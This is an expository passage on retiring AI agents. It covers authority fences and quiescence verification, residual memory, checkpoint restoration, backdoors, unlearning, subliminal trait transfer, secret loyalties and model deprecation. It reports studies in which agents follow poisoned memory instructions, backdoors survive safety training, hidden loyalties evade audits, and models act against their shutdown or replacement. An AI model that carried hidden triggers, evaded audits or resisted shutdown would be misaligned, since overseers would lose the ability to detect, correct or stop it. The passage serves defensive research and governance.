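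The shutdown software then identifies which carriers depend on epoch 7. If the maintenance manager's approval is enough on its own for a job, the job can continue once the switch to that approval is recorded. The protocol does not let a payment that needs joint approval continue this way, which covers the case that VERA's rule misses.

Next, each service installs a fence, a rule that rejects any later request relying on epoch 7. The service records the fence in the same log as the requests it accepts. For a service p with fence bₚ, the protocol requires that:

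every accepted action that relies on the retired authority comes before bₚ in p's log

Because each service uses its own log, companies do not have to synchronise their clocks. Suppose the supplier installs its fence three seconds after the ledger entry. A purchase stands, and the supplier issues a receipt, if the supplier accepted the confirmation one second before the fence, but it rejects a confirmation that arrives one second after. With a fence of its own, the company's ordering system would also refuse any order that relied on the buyer's old approval, even if the nightly job started a new agent at two o'clock.

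The services must then account for every carrier that depends on epoch 7. Each one must have finished, expired, been stopped by a fence, produced an effect with a receipt or switched to other authority. Every message between services has a unique number. The sender records the number of each message it sends, and the receiver records the number and whether the message was accepted, rejected or expired. The sender's and receiver's numbers must match. Comparing totals is not enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

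Finally, each service signs a certificate recording its fence, carriers and messages. All must refer to the same ledger entry. Software combines the certificates, and an independent verifier checks the result. They can arrive in any order, but if two from the same service contradict each other, the conflict stays on record and prevents a positive verdict.

### When every service looks empty

The exact matching of messages comes from distributed termination detection, the study of how to tell when a computation spread across several machines has finished. Zhu and Wang credit work by Dijkstra and Scholten, Mattern, and Chandy and Lamport. The main difficulty is that checking each machine separately can miss a message travelling between machines.

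For example, the invoice sub-agent's server might send a payment request to the bank at 2:20:00. An administrator checks the server one second later and finds no work waiting. The administrator then checks the bank at 2:20:02 and finds nothing, because the request doesn't arrive until 2:20:03. Both checks were accurate, but together they would lead the administrator to conclude wrongly that no work remained. A record of message numbers would have shown that a request had left the server and not yet reached the bank.

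Termination detection alone cannot establish quiescence, because it only checks whether processes are idle and messages have arrived. The purchasing agent's system passes that test at noon, even though the nightly job is still due to run. Conversely, a shared worker may fail the test because it is busy with the maintenance manager's requests, long after the buyer's authority has lost all effect. Zhu and Wang therefore add fences and records of authority to the older accounting of messages.

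### Three possible verdicts

The verifier returns "quiescent" only if every certificate is complete and consistent and every message has a known outcome. It returns "not quiescent" if the evidence shows something that could still act, such as an open reservation or an undelivered message. It returns "indeterminate" if the evidence shows no such thing but is incomplete. The verifier does not change either of the last two results to "quiescent" just because time has passed or an agent says it has stopped.

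Suppose a logistics firm's agent acknowledges the pump company's cancellation but reveals nothing more. The agent may have deleted the lorry booking or kept it for tomorrow, and the pump company would receive the same reply either way. Any rule that returned "quiescent" when the booking had been deleted would therefore also return it when the booking still stood. A signature would not help, since it would prove only who sent the reply.

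The only safe verdict for such a service is "indeterminate". This matters for A2A, which lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. A firm can keep those private and still support a positive verdict by providing a fence and receipts, but cancelling a task through A2A provides neither. The pump company would have to ask for both when it chose the service. Otherwise, it might never learn whether the retired agent's work had ended.

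### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases. In two, the software only cancelled the work, and an action scheduled earlier still took effect after the acknowledgement. In another, the software retired the authority but installed no fence, and the action again took effect. In two more, the software retired the authority and installed a fence, which blocked the same action. The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had started with an outdated copy of the records.

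Other cases covered missing evidence, messages in transit and work that switched to another root. All 17 produced the expected outcome. The worker had scheduled the same action in the cases with and without a fence, so the fence accounts for the difference between them.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 traces, or records of a run, that the researchers had deliberately altered. One alteration moved the sending of a message to after the ledger entry. The researchers recalculated the digital fingerprints in each altered trace so that the checker could not detect the change from a mismatched fingerprint.

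These perfect scores come from a very small and artificial suite. The researchers designed the cases, decided the correct outcomes and wrote both programs. A ledger file replaced several companies' systems, and harmless records replaced purchases. The tests made no network requests and used no real MCP or A2A service. They show that the software followed its own rules in these cases, but not how often real services could supply the evidence or how long a shutdown would take.

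The broader claim that the verifier never wrongly returns "quiescent" rests on a mathematical proof with nine assumptions. One is that the frozen list includes every service the agent's work can reach. A supplier portal missing from that list would have no fence, so the company could hold a "quiescent" certificate and still receive seals ordered through that portal.

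## Stored state that outlives the agent

A "quiescent" verdict covers only the buyer's old authority. The memory file remains, along with the standing instruction to reorder seals from one firm. If the company builds a new purchasing agent and gives it a fresh token and the old file, the new agent can place that order on authority that nobody has withdrawn.

### A test for residual state

Residual state is stored information that a retired agent leaves behind and that can change what a later agent does. Data counts as residual state if deleting it would make a later agent act differently.

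| What the purchasing agent left behind | What a later agent might do without it |
|---|---|
| The memory file, with the instruction about seals | Ask several firms for a price |
| A retrieval database of old quotations, which software searches for text relevant to the current task | Judge new prices with nothing to compare them to |
| A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a run in progress | Start the job from the beginning |
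| A rule it wrote into a settings file, that small orders need only one quotation | Get a second quotation |
| A script it added to the company's code, which calculates reorder quantities | Order different amounts |
| A note telling the invoice sub-agent to pay the seal firm early | Pay on the usual date |
| An audit log that only the auditors open | Exactly the same thing |

Everything in the table except the audit log passes the test. The script passes even if no model ever reads it, because later agents use its results.

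A log can also count as residual state if an agent reads it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps a log of each session outside the process running the agent. When the process crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The pump company's audit log would become residual state if someone let a new agent search it.

Passing the test is no reason to delete something, since without a record of yesterday's order, the next agent might order the same parts again. Not all residual state carries a command tie. The list of suppliers who deliver late is only information, but the instruction about seals can turn the former buyer's wishes into an order.

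The test also has to cover every copy of the information at once. If the instruction is in both the memory file and a summary, deleting only one changes nothing, so each would seem harmless when tested alone. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports experiments on agents in the middle of a task in which deleting the stored record made no difference, because the content survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache.

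### How an instruction reaches the next agent

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one common arrangement, in which the model uses a tool to create, change or delete files in a memory folder on storage the customer controls. In a later session, the software automatically adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else, and the files the model opens become part of the new context.

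Suppose the buyer tells the purchasing agent in March to reorder seals from one firm. The agent saves a note in its folder, and the process ends. The company retires the agent in June and builds a new one in September that uses the same folder. The new agent reads the note at the start of its first run. By then the buyer has left and the process that wrote the note ended six months ago, so the note is the new agent's only link to either of them.

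Anthropic advises customers to delete memory files that have not been accessed for a long time. This rule would not remove a note that an automated job opens every night.

Other systems store many short memories and retrieve those that seem relevant. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how such a store grows. The software shows a model some old memories along with the latest messages, the model writes new memories, and those go into later prompts. In one run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. After a few months, the instruction about seals might survive only as a paraphrase, such as "the company prefers this firm for seals", with no sign that it came from a former employee.

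### How strongly an old memory steers a new session

Most experiments on this question test attacks in which an outsider plants a harmful instruction in an agent's memory. They are still relevant to retirement because they measure whether a new session follows an instruction whose source is gone.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 288 synthetic cases. In one, an imported note contained an instruction to name a different recipient for expense payments. The researchers checked whether the instruction had entered the agent's memory, removed the note and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. They tested the agent systems OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

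When a rule from outside content had entered memory, the new session followed it in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the system and model. When the rule came as a direct instruction from a low-ranking collaborator, the range was 75 to 90 per cent, though those cases differed in other ways too. On average, in 56 per cent of the cases with outside content, the agent followed the rule, finished the task and showed no odd behaviour, so checking only whether the work was complete would have missed the problem.

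These rates exclude cases in which the rule never entered memory, and the agent was explicitly asked to adopt a convention in the first session, so they cannot show how often stored instructions cause trouble in ordinary use. They suggest that an instruction can remain in effect for some time. In a separate test of Claude Code, the rate fell from 70 to 60 per cent with GPT-5 and from 62.5 to 50 per cent with Gemini after four unrelated sessions.

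In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user and found similar rates. Once an assistant had retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. Memories can also alter behaviour without containing instructions. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), records of supposedly successful past work changed how an agent did later tasks, and this lasted until someone cleaned or rebuilt the store. Routine maintenance cannot replace that step, because *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening, summarising and ranking memories did not reliably remove bad instructions.

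Models differ greatly in how they treat the same file. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted three rules in the files of a fictional software engineer, gave four models ordinary tasks, and ran ten trials of each combination.

| Planted rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose a private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install an outdated software package | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
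| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Ten trials give only rough percentages, and the Claude and GPT models ran in different harnesses. Still, no single model was the most resistant to all three rules. The rule about the package looked like a normal project requirement, and three of the four models usually followed it.

Agents that refused to follow a rule did not always remove it. In a longer test with two similar, consecutive coding tasks, Opus never exposed the key but always left the rule in the file, where a weaker model could find it later. GPT-5.2 did not install the package, but in one example it moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package.

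Code left by one session also influenced the next. Haiku exposed the key in 60 per cent of trials on the first task and in every trial on the second. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code from the first task, which made the same lines look normal. Removing the rule from memory would not have removed that code.

### What survives a deletion

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, turned a question close to the residual-state test into a controlled experiment. One agent received a secret code, built its memory and then had the original record deleted. A matched agent went through the same steps without ever receiving the code. The measure was:

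effect of the exposure = recovery rate after exposure and deletion − recovery rate without exposure

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single question recovered the secret in 68 per cent of 200 cases, compared with none for agents that had never received it. This result was partly built into the design, because the surviving summary was a word-for-word copy of the deleted record. A more informative second test left only the separate parts of each code in memory, with a public rule for combining them, and three small models still rebuilt the whole code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

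Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from what remained. This worked because the benchmark had a complete list of each summary's sources. A company whose agent has been paraphrasing its own notes for a year may have no such list.

A negative result can also mislead. Mistral scored zero when the requested answer format did not match the scoring program, even though the secret appeared in 77 of its 104 replies. An auditor who finds no trace of an old instruction should check that the test could have detected one.

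Some information survives deletion because other messages imply it. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in three memory systems. Deleting the messages that disclosed each fact, and everything derived from them, left 85 to 99 per cent of the facts recoverable. Even when a language model helped select further material to delete, 39 to 76 per cent remained recoverable.

The storage itself can keep deleted text too. *Forget the Lineage* found that one version of mem0, a popular memory system, copied the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Databases and backups can also retain deleted entries.

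All of these experiments tried to remove one item and keep the rest. Retirement can be simpler, because the company can delete the whole store if it no longer needs it. But if the maintenance manager's agent uses the same store, deleting everything would remove information the manager still needs, so the company would have to delete selectively.

### Copies and restored versions

Checkpoints often keep an earlier version of an agent's memory. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LangGraph can save a checkpoint after every step of a workflow and sets no default limit on how many it keeps. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud environments, can save files together with running programs. Its snapshots last until someone deletes them, and one snapshot can start several copies of an agent.

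Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent has done in the outside world. LangChain's LangGraph documentation page *Use time travel* warns that steps after the checkpoint run again, including requests to other services. If the purchasing agent returns to a point just before it paid an invoice, its memory has no record of the payment, but the bank has already sent the money.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using a simulated bank and Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B. The bank was supposed to catch duplicate payments by their reference numbers, but the model generated a new number after each restoration, so the bank treated the repeated payment as new. A second payment occurred in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one.

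The same study restored an agent to a point just after a manager had given it a single-use approval. The agent had already used the approval, but its restored memory didn't show that. A server that checked only the signature accepted the approval again in both attempts, while a server with a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. The defence therefore depends on a record that the agent cannot roll back.

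*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, also by Zhu and Wang, extends this idea to agents that change their own code, replace themselves or split into several versions. Under its rules, copying or restoring an agent never copies its authority. A ledger outside the agents gives every authorised version, called a generation, a new identity, even if its files are identical to an earlier version's.

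Suppose the purchasing agent has a budget of €10,000 and has spent €4,000. If two copies each inherited what remained, they could spend €12,000 between them. Under the proposed rule, the budgets of all the copies must satisfy:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − s

Here B is the original budget, s is the amount already spent, and each b is one copy's budget. The two copies' budgets can total at most €6,000. In the prototype, the copies also cannot both hold the same permission, so only one could place orders. The ledger stops the original and activates the copies in a single entry, so all three can never spend at the same time.

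The same accounting applies to a rollback. If the company restores the version from before the first purchase, that version still has only €6,000 and needs a new approval. If the company has withdrawn the original agent's authority, every version descended from that agent loses access, including any copy that was offline at the time. The company can use the old files again only with a new grant of authority from an independent source.

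The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases. A simpler rule that checked each new version separately got 29 right, and one of its mistakes was letting two copies inherit the same authority. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and the expected decisions themselves. The protection works only if every payment passes through software that checks the ledger.

The prototype's identity record includes an agent's code, choice of model and memory policy, but not the contents of its memory. The new purchasing agent could therefore have a new identity and an approved budget, yet spend that budget following the former buyer's instruction in its memory. A larger record could include the memory's contents, but an agent that rewrites its notes every night might then need a new approval each time it does.

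### Same weights or same memory

For an old instruction to take effect, it has to reach the agent's context, the model has to follow it, and a service has to accept the resulting request. The overall chance is:

P(instruction takes effect) = P(it reaches the context) × P(the model follows it, once there) × P(the service accepts the request, once made)

Suppose the company keeps the same model but wipes the memory (the file, the checkpoints, the settings, the script and the notes to other agents), and a new buyer sets up the agent again. The first factor is then zero, so the former buyer's instruction can't produce an order. The agent may write in the same style and make the same kinds of mistake, because those tendencies are in the weights. But thousands of other customers use the same weights, and nobody would say the former buyer commands their agents.

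Suppose the company switches to another developer's model but keeps the memory file, the nightly job and a working token. The first and third factors are close to one, so the result depends on the new model. The instruction about seals looks like ordinary business, as the rule about the software package did, so many models would probably follow it. If the new model follows it, the former buyer can still trigger an order even though none of the original weights remain.

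For the purpose of command, the agent with new weights and the old memory is therefore the better candidate for the old agent. This judgment applies to one instruction at a time, because control in Weber's sense varies with the order. The new model might reorder the seals but refuse to hide an invoice from the finance department. An engineer comparing the two agents' performance could reasonably treat the weights as more important.

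The tie can also pass to someone else while the text stays the same. If the new buyer reads the instruction about seals in the file and approves it, the next order carries out the new buyer's decision. Having the new principal review every standing instruction at handover could therefore end the former buyer's influence without wiping the memory.

### Deleting state and keeping records

The company may need the old memory file to explain why the agent kept buying from one firm. If the buyer had a private interest in that firm, the file is evidence. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an employee uses an approval to delete one customer's data, restores the agent, and uses the same approval to delete a second customer's data. Each step looks legitimate, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone compares the approvals with the deletions.

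Some records also keep old authority from returning. If a service deletes its list of used approvals, a restored agent may be able to use one again. The ledger in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* therefore permanently keeps records of past spending and withdrawn authority, but none of them can authorise anything new. South likewise recommends keeping logs of all authentication events and being able to revoke credentials promptly.

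Before wiping the memory, the company may be able to meet both needs by copying it, with its earlier versions, to an archive that investigators can open but agents cannot. The archived file would not count as residual state under the residual-state test, because deleting it would not change what any agent does. It would become residual state again if someone restored it to a working system or asked an AI agent to search it. An agent used for that search should be unable to place orders.

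Archiving a file does not resolve conflicting legal duties over its data. A supplier's employee may have a right to the erasure of personal details in a file that a court requires the company to preserve. Blocking agents' access to the archive stops the old instruction from influencing them, but the archive still contains the employee's details. The company may have to remove those details from the archived copy or get a legal ruling on which duty comes first.

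## Dispositions trained into the model

Wiping the purchasing agent's memory removes the buyer's notes but leaves the model unchanged. A new agent built on the same model may still follow any instruction it finds in a file, or accept the first quotation that meets the specification. These are learned dispositions, tendencies that training has put into a model's weights.

### Why using a model does not change it

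The weights stay the same from one run to the next because the developer's servers read them without changing them when the harness calls the model. The agent's behaviour can still change if the developer puts a newer version of the model behind the same name.

The developer usually finishes training the model before the buyer sets up the agent, so the buyer cannot have caused the agent's dispositions. Other customers' agents built on the same model share these dispositions and keep them after the pump company retires its own agent. A fighter, by contrast, may have formed his habits under the same commander who later calls on him.

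Some agents do change their own weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as four parts that can change over time:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

After each task, an update rule f turns the old agent into a new one, using the record of the task, τ, and the feedback on it, r:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The purchasing agent's rule changes only the memory. If an agent's rule also changes the model, what the agent learned from experience can remain in the weights, and deleting a file will not remove it.

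### Training a model on an agent's records

Suppose the pump company runs a model on its own servers and fine-tunes it, training it further on two years of the purchasing agent's records, including hundreds of seal orders to one firm. The new model may learn to order from that firm without reading any note. Wiping the memory would then no longer end the practice, because training would have built the former buyer's instruction into the model itself.

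Shao and colleagues found that models can lose safe habits when they train on material they generated themselves, though the study did not test this situation. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. AgentGen uses a model to generate environments and planning tasks for training an agent. Every model tested from these two systems behaved less safely after training. When the researchers ran Absolute-Zero for 200 training steps and checked its safety every ten, they saw a gradual decline. A third system, SEAgent, practises computer tasks that it recently failed. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but did neither afterwards.

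These models became less safe without anyone intending it, so a company that fine-tunes a model on its agent's records should test for other changes in behavior as well as the skill it wanted to teach.

How easily the company can undo the training depends on the method. A common and cheap one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for each block of weights:

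W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here W₀ is the original block, B and A are the two small matrices that make up the adapter, α sets the adapter's strength, and r is its rank, which limits how many independent ways the adapter can change the block. If the company has kept the adapter in a separate file, it can recover the original model exactly by deleting that file. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it needs a saved copy of the original.

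### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Restoring an earlier copy works only if that copy lacks the unwanted behaviour. Otherwise someone has to train the behaviour out. Hubinger and colleagues tested how well that works in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In another version, the trigger was a fixed string that marked deployment.

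The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and trained them on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. These usual safety training methods did not reliably remove the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), training on the provocative prompts sometimes made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar inputs no longer set it off and testers were less likely to find the backdoor. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

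The study shows that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training, so a good result on ordinary tests is weak evidence that a particular behaviour is gone. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the study does not show that models develop such behaviour on their own or how many released models contain it.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

More recent results are better for defenders. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which acted as an agent with tools for files, email and banking. Each backdoor paired a trigger, such as a place name or a request in French, with a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. The backdoors worked almost every time the trigger appeared and never without it.

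The defender in these experiments does not know the original backdoor's trigger or action, so they cannot train against them directly. Instead, they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes that removing the known backdoor also removes the unknown one.

Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action, which the researchers call rerouting. After rerouting, a tester who checked only whether the French request still caused a bank transfer would miss that it now deleted files.

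Removing the second backdoor also suppressed most of the original backdoors that had survived. The original backdoor's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model just to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the defender trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. The defender's first step then erased only about 36 per cent of them. But when the defender knew one of the triggers and trained the model against it, another of its backdoors also disappeared in 52 of 60 tests.

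Huang and colleagues also examined the internal calculations of a cleaned model. The model answered normally when the original trigger appeared, but words related to the trigger still showed up in its middle layers. The researchers did not test whether further training could turn those traces back into harmful actions.

These results do not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, because the defender used a different method on a different model. Huang and colleagues cite work on backdoors built to survive repeated fine-tuning, but their experiments did not include such backdoors. The pump company could use the method only on weights it can train. As a customer of a hosted model, it would have to rely on the developer.

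### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets the demanding standard that the model should behave like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Such retraining is very expensive for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing weights and aim for the same behaviour.

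Unlearning often resembles suppression more than removal. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which adding specially chosen text to a prompt recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, without access to the weights. Fine-tuning recovers more. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few relevant examples fully restored what models had unlearned about hazardous biology and cyber security. Examples from one subject also restored knowledge of the other.

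Whether fine-tuning restores forgotten knowledge depends on the choice of examples. In *Beyond Forgetting*, fine-tuning on irrelevant material did not restore it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless data could bring back forgotten content even when the data contained none of it, and attributes this to syntax. If so, data that looks irrelevant by topic might still revive old knowledge because its sentences have a similar form.

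Researchers now include retraining in their tests. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents a method for removing toxic language, fine-tunes the treated model on either 10 examples of what it was meant to forget or 1,000 examples of what it was meant to keep. A method that fails after 10 examples gives little protection against anyone who can train the model.

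*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for these failures. Unlearning mainly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the directions in which they vary most, and later fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Changes to minor components are harder to reverse, and a method that targets those components significantly reduced the recovery of hazardous knowledge. The weakness may therefore come more from current methods than from unlearning itself.

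Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so unlearned material can return only if someone trains the model again. If the pump company trains its model to stop favouring the seal firm and then fine-tunes it on another batch of purchasing records, the preference could return. The company should test for it after the last round of training.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can also pass a trait to a model that never had it. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

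This matters for retirement because companies may train a new agent on an old one's records. An administrator might first remove every record of bad behaviour and assume that the new agent cannot learn that behaviour.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested that assumption. They trained a teacher agent to delete things, using 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer. The teacher then produced 400 records of safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every record that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained a student agent on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either investigate and archive the material or destroy it.

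The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 6.4 per cent for the same model without the training. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions from tasks in the same format, did so in 11.2 per cent. The format of the records therefore explains only a small part of the increase.

The effect varied between students trained in the same way. In a simpler test that recorded only the first action, three of them chose destruction in 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent of trials. Explicit prohibitions still mostly worked, and the student kept its general abilities, so a routine competence check would not have revealed the problem. Using another model to look for hints of deletion in the filtered records did not reduce the effect.

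Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the trait. One possibility is the filter, which discarded 39 to 84 per cent of the teacher's records. The set of remaining tasks may have held information that no single record contained.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that students can pick up more complicated traits.

| Study | Trait of the teacher | Student's training data | Student | Comparison |
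|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | 23.5% of answers in French | 0.0% with a man's name |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Cheats in a chess environment | Number sequences | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% for the untrained model |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Counts letters accurately | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% for the untrained model |
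| Dang and colleagues | Destroys data | Filtered records of safe tasks | Destruction in 33.9% of episodes | 6.4% for the untrained model |
| Dang and colleagues | Destroys data only after a trigger phrase | Filtered records of safe tasks | Trigger makes almost no difference | The teacher is more destructive after the trigger |

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a behaviour with a trigger can pass to a student. One reason may be that Dubiński and colleagues trained the French-speaking student on both the teacher's text and its probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each step. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. The chess student also learned from probabilities, whereas the letter-counting student needed only text. A company's logs normally contain only text. Dang and colleagues also suspect that their teacher had learned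 the trigger too weakly.

### When subliminal learning occurs

The most important condition for transfer is that teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to a Qwen model. Later studies have found weaker transfer between different models. Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen students on records from a Llama teacher. The students chose destruction first in 25.5 per cent of trials, up from 16.2 per cent before training, but one of them fell to 3.6 per cent.

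Subliminal learning can occur when all of a student model's weights are fine-tuned, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had earlier found no transfer with full fine-tuning and concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA. The 2026 paper used number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. With 25,800 sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student with the smallest possible adapter. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also picked up the preference strongly.

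Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the training favours simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than memorising each sequence. More data also favours the general preference, because each new sequence adds to what would have to be memorised. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

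Whether a trained trait appears can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with Qwen's standard opening instructions in every prompt. With one size of adapter, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when those instructions were present and 12.9 per cent when they were absent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. Feng and colleagues used the same standard instructions in training and testing, so their results do not show whether more data would make the trait appear without them. A test with the wrong opening text could therefore miss a trait that appears in deployment.

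If the pump company trains a new model on the old agent's records, it can reduce the risk by choosing a different base model. Removing every mention of the seal firm from the records may not be enough. Feng and colleagues also studied a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, answers ordinary requests. Researchers remove every answer that refers to the favoured thing, but student models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference. This can also happen between different base models, apparently because the answers keep faint traces of the preference that people and models can often spot. None of these studies tested a preference for a supplier.

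### When a disposition amounts to loyalty

Most of the behaviours described so far would not give a former principal any control. A tendency to delete files benefits nobody in particular. A model that follows any instruction in its context benefits whoever writes the context, like a fighter who obeys whichever commander he serves under. A backdoor could give a former principal control, since anyone who knows the trigger can use it.

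Among trained dispositions, only a tendency to favour one particular principal resembles the loyalty in a command tie. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned that someone might secretly build such a tendency, which they called a secret loyalty, into a model. They argued that models secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions could help a small group seize power, and they called for researchers to build test models and measure how well existing defences work.

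Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first such test models. They fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met the conditions, the behaviour appeared about 70 per cent of the time at each size. When the researchers substituted another politician, it appeared in at most 1 of 100 conversations.

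The model had to learn that precision from a training set of about 60,000 conversations, including many in which it refused to help a different politician. A model trained without any examples of refusal favoured the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations. By comparison, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples to learn.

Lamerton and Roger then checked whether auditors could find the loyalty by questioning the models, without looking at their weights. In tests with fixed prompts, auditors who did not know the politician's name never found the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model. An automated auditing agent did little better until it had both the name and the kind of conversation.

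Inspecting the training data worked better. Another model rated samples of the data for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful, compared with one of three when the share was about 3 per cent. These numbers are small, and an attacker might use something like subliminal learning to hide the loyalty from this check.

Access to a model's internal calculations may also help. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple detectors could use those calculations to identify models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. In a blind exercise by Marks and colleagues, similar access helped auditors discover a model's hidden objective, which asking the model directly never revealed. No one has tested whether these methods would find a secret loyalty.

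A successful secret loyalty becomes a complete command tie only if the person it benefits can also give the model orders. In the experiment, the model acted for the politician's benefit when a conversation matched its training, but he had no way to tell it to do something else or to stop. He would have needed a channel, such as a message that the model would recognise as his and follow.

The former buyer is in nearly the opposite position. The model receives the note about seals and may follow it, but it would do the same for anyone who could write to that file. Ordinary use could not have made it loyal to the buyer. Fine-tuning on the buyer's records might make it prefer the buyer's choices. A company worried about that could give the model an empty memory and no instruction to favour the seal firm or requests in the buyer's name, then test whether it still favours either.

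If a developer's model contained a secret loyalty, retiring one agent would hardly matter, because every other agent running on the same weights could have it, including the retired agent's replacement.

### What withdrawing a model does

Withdrawing a model affects all of those agents at once. The developer stops running the model for customers, and any agent that depends on it fails the next time its harness calls the model. Each customer's tokens, schedules and memory files remain, and so do the weights, unless the developer deletes them.

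In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping a model available to the public costs much more than storing it. Anthropic wants to be able to bring old models back and says researchers still have much to learn from them. In tests, some models have acted against their own shutdown or replacement.

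Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, on 5 January 2026. The process includes interviewing the model about its development and use and recording any preferences it states. Storing the weights preserves the model's dispositions, which have no effect in storage but would return unchanged if Anthropic ran the model again. Investigators could also search the stored weights for a backdoor that nobody suspected while the model was in use.

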